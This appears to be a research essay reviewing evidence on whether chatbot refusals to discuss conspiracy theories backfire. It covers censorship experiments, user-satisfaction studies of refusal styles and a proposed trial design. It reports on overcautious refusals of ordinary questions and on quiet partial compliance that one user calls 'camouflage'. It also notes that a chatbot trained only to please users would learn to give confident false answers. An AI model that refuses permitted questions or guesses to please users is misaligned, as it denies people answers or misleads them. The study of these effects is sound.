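The 1975 experiment involved 194 psychology students at the University of North Carolina. The experimenter told small groups that they would hear a tape arguing either that "police should never be allowed on university campuses", which most students disagreed with, or that mixed dormitories are good for university life, which most agreed with. He then told most of the groups that he couldn't play it because a campus organisation had objected. The organisation was either the YM-YWCA, which students liked, or the John Birch Society, a right-wing group they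 disliked.

Some students also heard that the organisation had just finished a two-year study of the issue and wanted the speech withheld until it had analysed the results. This was meant to make the censor look like an expert. Control groups heard nothing about censorship and expected the tape to play. A second experimenter, who didn't know what each group had heard, then collected their opinions in what looked like an unrelated survey. The averages, on a scale from 1 (agree) to 21 (disagree), were:

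| Who banned the speech | Police should never be on campus | Mixed dormitories are good |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control) | 16.4 | 7.2 |
| Liked group, expert | 17.5 | 5.0 |
| Liked group, not expert | 12.4 | 4.9 |
| Disliked group, expert | 11.0 | 5.4 |
| Disliked group, not expert | 11.5 | 5.0 |

In seven of the eight cases, the ban moved students' opinions towards the position in the speech. The exception was when an expert group that students liked banned a speech they already disagreed with. Those students moved slightly the other way, though this could be chance, and became less keen to hear the tape. In the other seven cases, students wanted to hear it much more than the controls did.

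On the police question, three of the bans moved opinion by 4 to 5.5 points, equivalent to 20 to 27 points on a 0–100 scale. This is much larger than the rough estimate of about two points for reactance to forceful advice. The students who moved furthest still ended up near the middle of the scale, so the ban seems to have made them stop opposing the idea without making them support it.

The true effect may well be smaller, because each version of the experiment had only six groups of three to five students, and large effects in small experiments often shrink when someone repeats them. Eyres had struggled to reproduce a related finding about reactance the year before. The three censorship experiments also came from the same few years, and all used students' opinions about a speech.

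It is also unclear why the bans had this effect. Worchel and colleagues inferred reactance from the pattern of results but did not measure whether the students felt angry or restricted. The students may instead have reasoned that nobody would ban a weak speech. This inference from silence would produce most of the same results in the table.

The researchers concluded that a censor gains nothing by giving reasons, because the students who moved away from the speech rated the reasons for the ban no better than other students did. This conclusion seems too strong. Those students had heard a fairly good reason, that the results of a two-year study were on their way, and they were the only ones for whom the ban didn't backfire. But the same reason didn't help the disliked group or stop students from moving further towards a view they already held. Reasons may help only when they come from a trusted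 source and concern a claim the listener already doubts.

If the experiment's results apply to chatbots, refusing to discuss a conspiracy theory would be safest with people who trust the company and don't believe the theory, but these people also least need protection from it.

The YM-YWCA lost some goodwill by censoring students, even though they generally liked it. On a scale from 1 (like) to 10 (dislike), its average rating was 3.3 among controls and 4.2 among students it had censored. The John Birch Society's rating didn't worsen, perhaps because students already disliked it or expected nothing better. A refusal could therefore hurt a popular chatbot's reputation more than a distrusted one's.

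As in Sensenig and Brehm's essay experiment, the students knew which way to shift their opinions, and they were judging their own preferences rather than a question of fact, such as the cause of a fire.

### When governments block information

Outside the laboratory, researchers have more often measured what people look up after censorship than what they come to believe. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, by Hobbs and Roberts, describes a good example. When the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, many users installed software to get round the block, and this software also gave them access to everything else the government had blocked. Views of long-blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including ones about Tiananmen Square and China's leaders, rose by about 160,000 that day. By the start of November, Chinese-language Twitter accounts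 had 33,750 more followers than expected from earlier trends.

Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, and it doesn't depend on political anger. People who wanted their photographs back also gained access to banned political content. Something similar could happen when a chatbot refuses an ordinary question. If Ruth installs a less restricted chatbot to get an answer about a fire, she still has it the next time she wonders about vaccines, and she may use it out of habit rather than defiance.

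Instagram is unusual, though, because millions of people used it every day and noticed immediately when it was gone. *Censored* (Roberts, 2018) argues that even censorship that is easy to get round can be extremely effective. Stanford FSI's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* describes the method as friction. A slow website or a missing search result is a small nuisance, but most people are busy, so it is enough to send them elsewhere. Censorship is more likely to backfire when people notice it, have a reason to want the information, and have the means to get it.

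An open chatbot refusal meets all three conditions better than most state censorship does. The user can see the refusal, she wanted the information enough to ask, and she can easily look for it elsewhere. A reply that leaves something out without saying so fails the first condition, though it may be more effective at keeping people ignorant. But typing a question takes little motivation, and many people who ask a chatbot about a rumour are probably only mildly curious. They may not bother with even a second search.

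People can also get used to censorship. Snurb (2026), in *User Experiences of Censorship in China*, summarises a conference paper in which Wenqing Cheng observes that many Chinese citizens are apathetic about censorship or even support it. Cheng suggests that this may be partly due to how they experience it, since a platform can notify users that it has restricted a post or hide the post without telling them. Chatbot users may also come to pay little attention to refusals, especially if they meet them often.

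Censorship can draw attention to an idea without making people believe it, though the two effects are easy to confuse. The usual example is the Streisand effect, named after Barbra Streisand's lawsuit over a photograph of her house. *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (Jansen and Martin, 2015) recounts how few people knew about the photograph until the lawsuit made it famous. People could look at it without changing their minds about anything. A refusal that goes viral can likewise introduce many people to a conspiracy theory without convincing most of them. Some may still believe it, and even a small share of a very large audience is a lot of people.

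Restrictions can also drive people away from good information. *The Spread of (Mis)information* (Rezaee, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment from early in the COVID-19 pandemic on Baang, a Pakistani social media platform for voice recordings. Users were randomly assigned to one of three versions of the platform. In the ordinary version, moderators dealt with false claims about the virus after they appeared. In the other two, moderators checked every post before it was published. They blocked false claims in one version and published them with a rebuttal in the other.

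Users of the two stricter versions spent 41% fewer minutes a day on the platform, so they heard 25% fewer minutes of Baang's official information about the virus, which 95% of users said they trusted more than posts from other users. The stricter versions reduced people's exposure to good information more than their exposure to false claims.

The drop in use isn't clear evidence that people resented censorship. Posts appeared late because each one was checked first, and among people who posted, use fell mostly after their first post, when they would have noticed the delay. In the ordinary version, people also used the platform more after hearing a false claim, so the strict versions may just have been less entertaining. Rezaee and colleagues did not test whether anyone's beliefs changed. Still, a company that judges refusals only by the falsehoods they prevent will miss any drop in use. A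 user who leaves after one refusal also misses the accurate answers she would have got to later questions.

### Claims of censorship

People who spread false claims often say that someone is trying to silence them. If suppression makes claims more believable, saying this should help them persuade others. *Alternative science against the corrupt elites?* reports a 2024 experiment that tested this idea on 900 adults in Singapore. Participants read misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines or genetically modified food, or something unrelated. Some versions of the misinformation included invented statistics and a scientific tone, some included accusations of censorship against the media, platforms and governments, and some included both.

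Adding the accusation made the misinformation less credible, by about a tenth of a standard deviation for the plain version and a quarter for the scientific-looking one. The invented statistics had made the false claims about as credible as the unrelated text, and the accusation removed much of that added credibility.

This may be partly because readers reacted to the tone of the accusations, which used capital letters and exclamation marks, as they often do online. Singaporeans also trust their institutions more than people in many countries do, so the same words might work better where more people expect the authorities to lie.

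Participants who agreed that self-serving elites control science and suppress dissent were less willing to get vaccinated and to eat genetically modified food when the scientific-looking misinformation came with an accusation of censorship. These results concern what participants intended to do, not how credible they found the message, and only the vaccination result remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Without the accusation, the people most suspicious of science became more willing to get vaccinated after reading the fake statistics, which is hard to explain and casts doubt on the whole pattern. The results justify a larger experiment on suspicious people, but they are not yet evidence that talk of censorship convinces them.

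People also disagree about what censorship is. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, surveyed 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2021. Each person saw two false headlines, one that suited their own party and one that suited the other, each with a note that fact-checkers had established it was false. They then said whether a social media company should remove each headline and whether removing it would be censorship.

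| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The company should remove the headline | 69% | 34% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

Even among people who agreed that a headline was false, Appel and colleagues found that Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to call its removal censorship. Belief in the headlines therefore does not fully explain Republicans' objections, although participants of both parties rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate despite the note. Whether a headline helped their own party also made no difference to whether people called its removal censorship.

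Many people object to the removal of content they think is false. A user who complains that a chatbot is "censoring" a conspiracy theory may have no sympathy for the theory and just think that companies shouldn't make such decisions. But the survey doesn't show that Republicans would react more strongly to a refusal. They may have learned their view from party leaders, who had been calling content removal censorship for years, and such views can change as the political situation changes.

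### Removing sources without a notice

In August 2026, several newspapers published reports that misinformation on social media hardly affects what people believe. *U.S. democracy doesn’t require the truth police*, a Washington Post editorial reprinted in the Tribune Chronicle, said that removing dubious sources from people's feeds for three months changed their beliefs "by approximately zero". It ended by claiming that stifling unpopular ideas usually backfires.

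These reports are based on *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026). Around the 2020 US election, the researchers studied nearly 16,000 consenting users and, for half of them, removed posts from sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. Those users saw about 70% less from such sources, but their attitudes and beliefs did not measurably change, even among those who had previously seen a lot of it.

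The result supports the editorial's first claim fairly well, but not its second. If stifling ideas usually backfired, the users whose feeds lost these sources should have become more convinced of false claims, and they didn't. But a missing post normally leaves no gap in a feed, so these users had little reason to resent the change or read meaning into it. The experiment tested what happens when people see less misinformation, whereas people who get a refusal also know that they aren't getting something.

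In University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu sets out several reasons why the experiment may have found so little:

- The change was small. On Facebook it removed about three of the 250 posts a typical user saw each day.
- Meta was already reducing falsehoods for everybody with 63 emergency election measures, which by one estimate cut the share of posts from these sources by about 24%. The comparison group was therefore not seeing an ordinary feed.
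- A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had caught it twice, so plenty of misleading material stayed up. For COVID-19 vaccines, the misleading posts that nobody flagged had an estimated 46 times the total impact of those that fact-checkers caught.

Exposure was also uneven. These sources supplied 1.1% of what the typical Facebook user saw, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of all such content. The estimates for the heaviest consumers were less precise, so the experiment can't rule out a modest effect on them. Twelve of the 30 researchers were current or former Meta employees, though the lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text.

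Even with these limits, the result weakens one argument for refusing. If removing most of the flagged sources from people's feeds for three months has no measurable effect, keeping one paragraph about a conspiracy theory out of a chat may not protect anyone much. The comparison isn't exact, because people scroll past most posts but read an answer to their own question more carefully. A chatbot's answer could therefore have a larger effect than three posts a day, which would be harmful if it endorsed the theory and helpful if it argued against it.

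### What is different about a private refusal

These experiments differ from a chatbot refusal in what people notice and what they wanted:

| Situation | What the person notices | Did she ask for it? | Who is responsible, as far as she knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned speech | That a group stopped a speech, and which side the speech took | No, but she expected to hear it | A named group |
| Source removed from a feed | Usually nothing | No | Nobody |
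| Accusation of censorship | Somebody's word that others are silencing them | No | Whoever the accuser blames |
| Chatbot refusal | That her own question got no answer | Yes | Often unclear |

Of the three, the banned speech is the closest to a chatbot's refusal, because people knew that something was missing. It also had the largest effect, and in the direction that critics of refusals fear. But the students knew who had stopped the speech and what it would have argued, whereas Ruth doesn't know who decided that the chatbot shouldn't discuss the fire or what it would have said. If she supposes that the answer would have confirmed that the fire was arson, the refusal resembles the banned speech. If she supposes that it would have been a dull paragraph about power lines, there is little for her to be drawn towards.

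People who hear an accusation of censorship have to take the accuser's word for it, and the accuser usually wants something from them. This may be why the accusation did so poorly in Singapore. But a user sees an AI's refusal for herself, in response to a question she chose, with nobody present who has a cause to promote.

Reading an accusation and then meeting a refusal seems more likely to strengthen a belief than either alone, though none of these experiments tested the combination. Suppose a forum post says that the power company started the Harlow Ridge fire and adds, "Ask any chatbot, they won't tell you." Ruth might find the post about as credible as the Singaporeans found theirs. Then she asks a chatbot, and it refuses, so she has confirmed the stranger's prediction herself. The stranger needed no inside knowledge to make that prediction and only had to try the question first. But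 Ruth may now trust the stranger more, including about the fire.

Privacy probably limits the damage in most cases. When a platform removes a post, the person who wrote it can complain to an audience, some of whom may have seen the post. When a chatbot refuses to answer Ruth, nobody else knows. If she closes the window, nobody is there to tell her it was a cover-up, and she may soon forget about it. But if she posts a screenshot, other people see a claim of censorship with some evidence. They can check it by asking the same question, although a chatbot may answer one person and refuse another, as PolitiFact's staff found when they tried the questions about the Trump shooting.

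## Experiments on chatbot refusals

Several studies since 2024 have found that people dislike chatbot refusals, and some kinds much more than others. The studies measured how satisfied or frustrated people were, or which of two replies they preferred, but not whether they believed a claim that the chatbot wouldn't discuss. They therefore provide good evidence about dissatisfaction, weaker evidence about reactance and suspicion, and no direct evidence about belief.

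### Ratings and votes

The oldest of these experiments, reported in *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It compared brief denials that gave no reason with three other styles, labelled factual, diverting and opinionated. One of its two studies covered requests the model was technically unable to fulfil, and the other covered requests that policy forbade. People found the brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting ones.

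Zheng and colleagues adapted these styles for their experiment with 480 people in the United States. Each participant put two questions to each of four chatbots and rated every reply, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings. Participants picked topics from a list, and the experimenters supplied the question and a reason for asking it. Someone who picked vaccination would ask "How do vaccines work?", either as a medical student with an assignment or as a person writing a speech that falsely calls vaccines harmful. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance, so participants couldn't rephrase a question or argue with a refusal.

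These are the average ratings that their estimates imply, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency | Willingness to use the chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Explained refusal | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

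Compared with a full answer, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by about 3.5 points, while partial compliance lowered it by 1.4. Partial compliance also lowered the other four positive ratings, which included helpfulness and ethical appropriateness, by less than half as much as a direct refusal did.

The assigned roles make these numbers harder to apply to real users. A person pretending to be a medical student has no stake in the answer, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't check whether participants stayed in character. A refusal might annoy someone more if they were really curious.

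People's reasons for asking may also affect how they react to a refusal. For half of the participants, the chatbots answered every harmless request and refused every harmful one, and for the other half they did the reverse. Zheng and colleagues conclude that people in harmful roles reacted worse to refusals, but their estimates seem to show the opposite. The sums of the estimates for each combination of role, refusal and group imply that people in harmless roles rated direct refusals about 0.7 points less satisfying than people in harmful roles did. The separate estimates behind the published conclusion aren't reliable, because any two of these factors determine the third and a regression can't separate their effects. Most people who ask about a conspiracy theory presumably have an innocent reason, so they may be among those who mind refusals most.

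One of the four chatbots dealt with false information, the category closest to conspiracy theories. Zheng and colleagues report only that participants rated its replies as slightly more compliant than replies about dangerous topics, by 0.2 points, and they don't break this category down by kind of refusal. The questions, which covered balanced diets, vaccines, inflation, investments and theories about alien life, were also far from conspiracy theories. No participants were wondering whether a claim was true, and those in the harmful roles were pretending to produce misinformation.

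*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed responses to real questions on Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read replies from two models and vote for the one they prefer. The study covered 49,938 of these comparisons, each limited to a single prompt. A program trained on 3,500 hand-labelled replies sorted the refusals into ethical ones, which cited reasons such as safety or the law, and technical ones, which cited the model's own limits. Its labels matched the hand labels for 88% of the replies that weren't used in training.

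| Reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Refusals probably tied so often because in many of these match-ups both models refused.

A 4% win rate is very low, but it doesn't measure how upset voters were. A voter may find a refusal reasonable and still prefer the reply that answers the question. Voters also saw two replies at once, so they could see when another model had answered. Chatbot users don't usually have that comparison, and it makes a refusal look more like a choice, much as Meta AI's long answer about Kamala Harris did. The votes are therefore better evidence about people who try several chatbots than about people who use only one.

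### What a reason changes

Technical refusals won twice as often as ethical ones in Chatbot Arena. The gap remained after Pasch controlled for which models were competing, how long the replies were and how closely they matched the prompt. With these controls, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points compared with an ordinary answer, and a technical refusal lowered it by 21.

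Users may well forgive "I don't have live prices" more easily than "that would be inappropriate". Part of the 16-point gap could also come from what the two groups of voters had asked for, because models refuse different requests for different reasons. If someone asks for today's gold price and one model replies that it has no live prices, the other may give a made-up number, and some voters will notice.

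Ethics, the most common reason chatbots give for refusing, is also a bad one to give if the stated reason accounts for much of the gap. Most of the refusals that Li and colleagues collected cited ethics, although those were replies to plainly harmful requests.

Voters were slightly more tolerant of refusals when the request was obviously a problem. Pasch ran the prompts that had drawn ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as hate, violence and illegal activity. Refusals won 11% of the time when the tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it hadn't. The tool flagged only 30% of these prompts. The rest included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The tool usually wouldn't flag a question about a conspiracy theory either, though Pasch did not look at such questions separately.

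Longer ethical refusals won more often. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a 9-point rise in the win rate, which is large compared with the average of 8%. Pasch takes this as support for giving context, reasons or alternatives. However, a similar increase was associated with an 8-point rise across replies of all kinds, so voters may just like long replies. Refusals that matched the wording of the prompt more closely also did better, but only by about 2 points.

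Nahar and colleagues provide better evidence about reasons, because they assigned them at random. Their 599 participants each read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and geography. A chatbot refused none of these, two or four. It wrote only that it was unable to answer, or added that it couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5:

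| Refusals | Satisfaction without a reason | Satisfaction with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 18 questions | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 of 18 questions | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for refusing clearly helped when refusals were rare. When they were more frequent, the improvement was clearly smaller and could have been due to chance. Even the best score, 1.91, means people were dissatisfied.

A reason lost most of its value between the second refusal and the fourth, which is a bit surprising. Repetition may explain it. People who met two refusals saw each reason once, while people who met four saw each reason twice, and by then it may have looked like boilerplate. Nahar and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they did find that it made no difference which of the two reasons the chatbot gave.

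Both reasons concern a lack of knowledge rather than a decision to withhold an answer, so the experiment doesn't show how people react to "my guidelines don't allow me to discuss this", which seems more likely to arouse suspicion. The experimenters also left out polarising subjects, so giving a reason might help much less, or much more, when the question is whether a shooting was staged.

Interviews about mental health support give a few hints about other reasons. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang and colleagues) surveyed 32 chatbot users and 21 mental health professionals, and interviewed 16 of these 53 people. Only 13 of the users had ever been refused while looking for support, and only six users were interviewed. One described blunt refusals as "corporate" and thought they sent a message about the company. Another preferred the companion app Replika, which would write, "Sorry, I'm still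 learning how to talk about this topic." That reason concerns the app's limits, like the technical refusals in Chatbot Arena, so the preference fits the voting data, but six people are far too few to establish a pattern.

### Refusals that people don't notice

Partial compliance did best among the ways of withholding an answer, even though it is the least open. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment rated it about as transparent as an explained refusal (4.4 versus 4.3).

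Participants may simply have given high ratings on every measure to replies that contained some information. They did notice that something was missing, since they rated partial compliance 1.3 points below a full answer on a 7-point scale of how far the chatbot had complied. But they rated a direct refusal 4.2 points below a full answer, so most apparently took a vague reply for a mediocre answer rather than a refusal.

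The experiment showed each participant only one such vague reply, so people had no chance to learn what these replies look like. A regular user interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* had learned to recognize the stock phrases that chatbots slipped into what looked like a normal continuation of the conversation. She granted that this might feel gentler to newcomers but called it "camouflage", and she had come to prefer blunt refusals because they were easy to identify. Someone who trusts a chatbot less after spotting this may also start to question its ordinary answers, an effect the experiment could not have detected.

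The nine models that Zheng and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely complied partially with requests. Developers often train models using reward models, which are programs that score replies. Several reward models scored direct refusals above partial compliance when the request had a harmful purpose. The models are old, so current ones may behave differently.

### Does it help to send people elsewhere?

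The results on redirection seem to conflict. Wester and colleagues found that people generally appreciated diverting denials. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, redirection scored only 2.8 out of 7 for satisfaction, and several people interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* resented it.

Much of the conflict between the two studies disappears when redirection is compared with the same kind of reply. Wester and colleagues compared diverting denials with other denials, including brief ones. In the data from Zheng and colleagues, redirection also scored better than a direct refusal, by 0.7 points on satisfaction and 0.9 on helpfulness. It compared badly only with replies that gave some information about the question. Compared with an explained refusal, it scored slightly better on helpfulness, clearly worse on transparency, and nearly the same on satisfaction and frustration.

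The interviews suggest that people's reactions depend on where the chatbot sends them. One man had been talking about how alcohol affected him as he got older, and the chatbot told him to speak to a doctor. He found this infantilising because he already knew he could call one. Another user did not want to call a crisis line for privacy reasons. A third was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it was right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, so he could act on the advice.

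These people wanted emotional support, which is very different from wanting to know who started a fire. But Gemini told people who asked about political rumours to "try Google Search", and that advice has the same weakness as "see a doctor", because users already know they can do it. A link to the investigators' report on the Harlow Ridge fire would give Ruth something she may not have found. None of these studies directly compared generic and specific redirections.

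People may also like a redirection that makes their beliefs less accurate. A user might be pleased with a link to a forum full of believers, for example. Ratings taken right after the reply can't measure this effect because nobody has followed the link yet.

### False answers against no answer

Half of the answers that Nahar and colleagues showed participants were false. The experimenters had models write a correct answer and a plausible wrong one to each question, then checked that the wrong one was wrong. This let them compare a chatbot guessing correctly, making something up, and refusing when it doesn't know the answer.

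People preferred true answers, then false answers, then refusals. They could partly tell false answers from true ones, rating the false ones about 0.8 points less accurate on average on a 5-point scale. But they were only about 0.75 points more satisfied with true answers than with false ones, compared with about 1.9 points more satisfied with true and false answers combined than with refusals.

This is a good reason not to judge refusals by satisfaction alone. OpenAI's ranking of outcomes puts no answer above a wrong one, and the participants' ratings put it below. A company that trained its chatbot only to please people would, on these figures, teach it to guess. (Participants had nothing at stake and would never act on the answers. Someone asking about a drug dose might feel differently.)

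People who are refused can take their question to another chatbot, and this preference makes that more worrying. One user interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused, and said Gemini couldn't go as deep but at least gave some guidance. If many people are more satisfied with a doubtful answer than with none, they may switch to another chatbot even if its answers aren't very good.

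Nahar and colleagues also asked participants how strongly they preferred definite answers to uncertainty. Participants with a strong preference rated the chatbots that refused about 0.4 points worse overall, on a 5-point scale, than the chatbot that always answered. They were also somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones. The people most bothered by refusals may therefore be easier to mislead when they look for answers elsewhere, but the experiment ended before they could do so.

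For everyone else, the damage to the chatbot's reputation was slight. Average opinions of it, covering qualities such as competence, warmth and trustworthiness, did not clearly differ between the five groups, so people can evidently hate a reply and still think well of the chatbot.

Neither two refusals nor four changed how accurate the other answers seemed. But the experiment may have understated any such effect, because the questions came in random order and a refusal can't affect an answer that someone has already rated. With two refusals among 18 questions, about a third of the answers would come before the first refusal on average. That could help to hide a small effect, though it isn't enough to hide a large one.

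### What these studies leave out

No published experiment appears to measure how strongly people believe a claim before and after a chatbot refuses to discuss it. The best-known studies of refusals all measure something else. Such an experiment could still exist in a journal that few people in this field read, or among the many tests that AI companies run but never publish.

Pasch's data are votes, which don't show why someone preferred a reply. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes from the same website to model which chatbot people prefer and whether they make risky requests at all. This is useful to a company worried about losing customers, but it isn't about belief either.

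The frustration question that Zheng and colleagues asked comes closest to measuring reactance. They told people to consider whether they felt blocked, disappointed with the usefulness of the reply, or annoyed at not getting what they wanted, so someone who felt restricted and someone who just found the reply useless could both rate their frustration a 6. *Polite But Boring?* separates these feelings better, but its chatbot corrected people's plans rather than refusing requests. Suspicion of suppression appears only in remarks from a few interviews, such as the one about corporate messages, and even those are more about the company's attitude than any hidden truth.

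Nahar and colleagues found that people's satisfaction with individual replies fell close to the bottom of the scale, but their opinion of the chatbot hardly changed. If dissatisfaction with a reply doesn't reliably affect even people's opinion of the chatbot, there is little reason to assume that it affects their beliefs about the cause of a wildfire.

*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of debunking dialogues, comes closest to testing how refusals affect belief. In one version of its experiment, the AI has to talk people out of a conspiracy theory without using evidence, counterarguments or reasoning. It still tells them that the theory is false, so it isn't refusing. But the experiment measures belief before and after the conversation, and another group chats with the AI about something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Researchers could test refusals by adding a group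 or two to a study like this.

### The missing trial

Such a trial would assign people at random to one of five groups:

| Group | What the chatbot does when asked about the claim |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Says that it can't answer, with no reason and no alternative |
| Explained refusal | Declines and says that its guidelines rule out the topic |
| Redirection | Declines and links to one particular source |
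| Evidence-based answer | Goes through the evidence for and against the claim |
| Unrelated chat | Talks about something else, and the claim never comes up |

The unrelated chat is there to show whether refusals strengthen belief, and the evidence-based answer to show what refusing costs.

The explained refusal should probably cite guidelines, because Nahar and colleagues have already tested reasons based on ignorance, and those seem less likely to backfire. A separate group for each reason would be even better. A partial compliance group would also be worth adding, since partial compliance annoys people least but nobody knows whether it also leaves their beliefs unchanged.

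**Participants.** Convinced believers have little room to become more convinced. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four studies that avoided this problem by asking each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, since uncertain people can move in either direction. However, the result might not apply to committed believers, who would need a separate trial.

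The same four studies had no group that chatted about an unrelated topic, because earlier work had found that such chats leave belief essentially unchanged. Leaving it out was reasonable when the expected effects were large. But refusals might change belief by only a point or two on a 100-point scale, and people's ratings could drift by that much simply from being asked twice.

In the original debunking experiments, people named a conspiracy theory, gave their evidence for it and then rated their belief in an AI's summary of what they had written. *Just the Facts* points out that the summary often included the evidence, so someone could lower their rating because one detail had turned out to be wrong and still believe in the conspiracy. In a trial of refusals, a participant like Ruth should rate one short sentence, such as "The power company started the Harlow Ridge fire on purpose", before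 she explains anything.

Participants have to type their own questions, because people who are playing a role may not feel that a refusal has deprived them of anything. Many will rephrase their questions after a refusal. The chatbot should keep refusing, because otherwise the people in the refusal groups who care most about the claim will get an answer. The researchers should also compare all participants by the group they were assigned to, including those who quit halfway.

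After the chat, researchers should measure belief in the claim first, because asking whether somebody is hiding the truth could plant the idea. They can then ask separately about satisfaction, reactance and suspicion of suppression. They could also ask how likely the chatbot would be to refuse if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. Dividing the first answer by the second gives the participant's own likelihood ratio. If belief rises mainly among people whose ratio is well above 1, they are probably treating the refusal as evidence. If it rises among angry people whatever their ratio, reactance is the better explanation.

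The researchers should follow up several weeks later, asking participants about their belief again and what they have looked up or discussed since. The effect could weaken or strengthen over time. In the survey for *Beyond the Single Turn*, people rated the long-term effects of refusals as better than the short-term ones (4.1 against 3.5 on a 7-point scale from harmful to helpful). But the survey was about mental health, and people were judging others' experiences and guessing about the future.

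People in an experiment know that researchers set up the chatbot, so they may attribute a refusal to the study or to a bug, and careful design may not prevent this. Ruth would have little reason to suspect a technology company of protecting the power company if she thought a university wrote the reply. An AI company could avoid this problem by running the trial inside its own product, with users who had agreed to take part in research. The results would be more realistic, but people might reasonably doubt that the company would publish unfavorable ones.

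### How many people it would need

The trial would have to be big. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 people.

Five groups make 7,850. That is for an effect of about two points on a 100-point scale, like the estimate for reactance.

Existing studies of refusals are far smaller. Nahar and colleagues had about 120 people in each group. If they had added a question about belief, they could have reliably detected only differences of about 0.36 standard deviations (seven points) or larger.

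Several things would change the number:

- **Adjusting for starting belief** lowers it. If people's ratings before and after have a correlation of 0.7, about 800 per group is enough.
- **Testing three kinds of refusal** against the unrelated chat raises it, because more tests mean more chances of a false alarm. With a strict correction for this, each group needs about 2,100.
- **People who drop out** before the follow-up raise it as well. If a quarter of them disappear, the researchers have to start with about 2,100 per group to have 1,570 left. It would be worse if angry people dropped out more often, since the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.
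- **Comparing types of people** is the most expensive. Suppose half of the participants distrust technology companies, and the researchers want to know whether refusals affect this half more, by 0.1 standard deviations. They would need four times as many people, or about 6,300 per group.

The last comparison may be the most important, because the effect could be close to zero for most people but large for a suspicious minority. Recruiting more suspicious people and deciding in advance which groups to compare would help.

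This research is feasible. Nahar and colleagues paid each participant $2.94 for a session that typically took about 17 minutes. At that rate, 7,850 people would cost around $23,000, plus the recruitment website's fees and the follow-up.

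## What searching or an argued answer does to the belief

Whether a refusal does harm depends on what the user does next and what the chatbot would have said. She may turn to a search engine or drop the subject, whereas an answer might have given her a good rebuttal or a persuasive falsehood. Researchers have measured how most of these affect belief, but nobody seems to have measured the effect of the refusal itself. People who looked up false news stories online became more likely to believe them, while believers who talked to an AI that argued against their conspiracy theory became less convinced. AI can also persuade undecided people to believe a conspiracy theory, which is part of the case for refusing.

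### Searching for a false story

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans classified popular news articles as true, false or misleading, or impossible to judge. Professional fact-checkers had rated some of the articles false or misleading. In two experiments, the researchers asked one group to search online before answering and compared it with a group they did not ask to search. In the other three, people judged an article, searched online, and judged it again.

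| Experiment | Comparison | Time since publication | Rise in the share calling a false article true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two groups | Up to 48 hours | 5.7 percentage points |
| 2 | Same people, before and after | Up to 48 hours | 7.1 points |
| 3 | Same people, before and after | 3 to 6 months | 6.6 points |
| 4 (COVID-19 articles) | Same people, before and after | Up to 72 hours | 6.7 points |
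| 5 (Google only) | Two groups | Up to 72 hours | 10.7 points |

In the first experiment, about 30% of the comparison group called a false article true, so a rise of 5.7 percentage points is a relative increase of almost a fifth.

Searching misled people more often than it corrected them. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had rightly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to "false". Some people might have changed their answers just from thinking about the article again, but the first and fifth experiments don't have this problem, and their results point the same way.

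The third experiment is the most discouraging because searching was still about as misleading as it had been in the first two days, even after fact-checkers had months to publish corrections of the same articles.

Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment. People may tend to find something that seems to confirm whatever they look up. That helps if the claim is true, but people usually search because they don't know whether it is.

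### What the search engine returned

In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the top ten Google results that people saw. Among people searching about false articles, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those searching about true ones. (The researchers used reliability scores from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites.)

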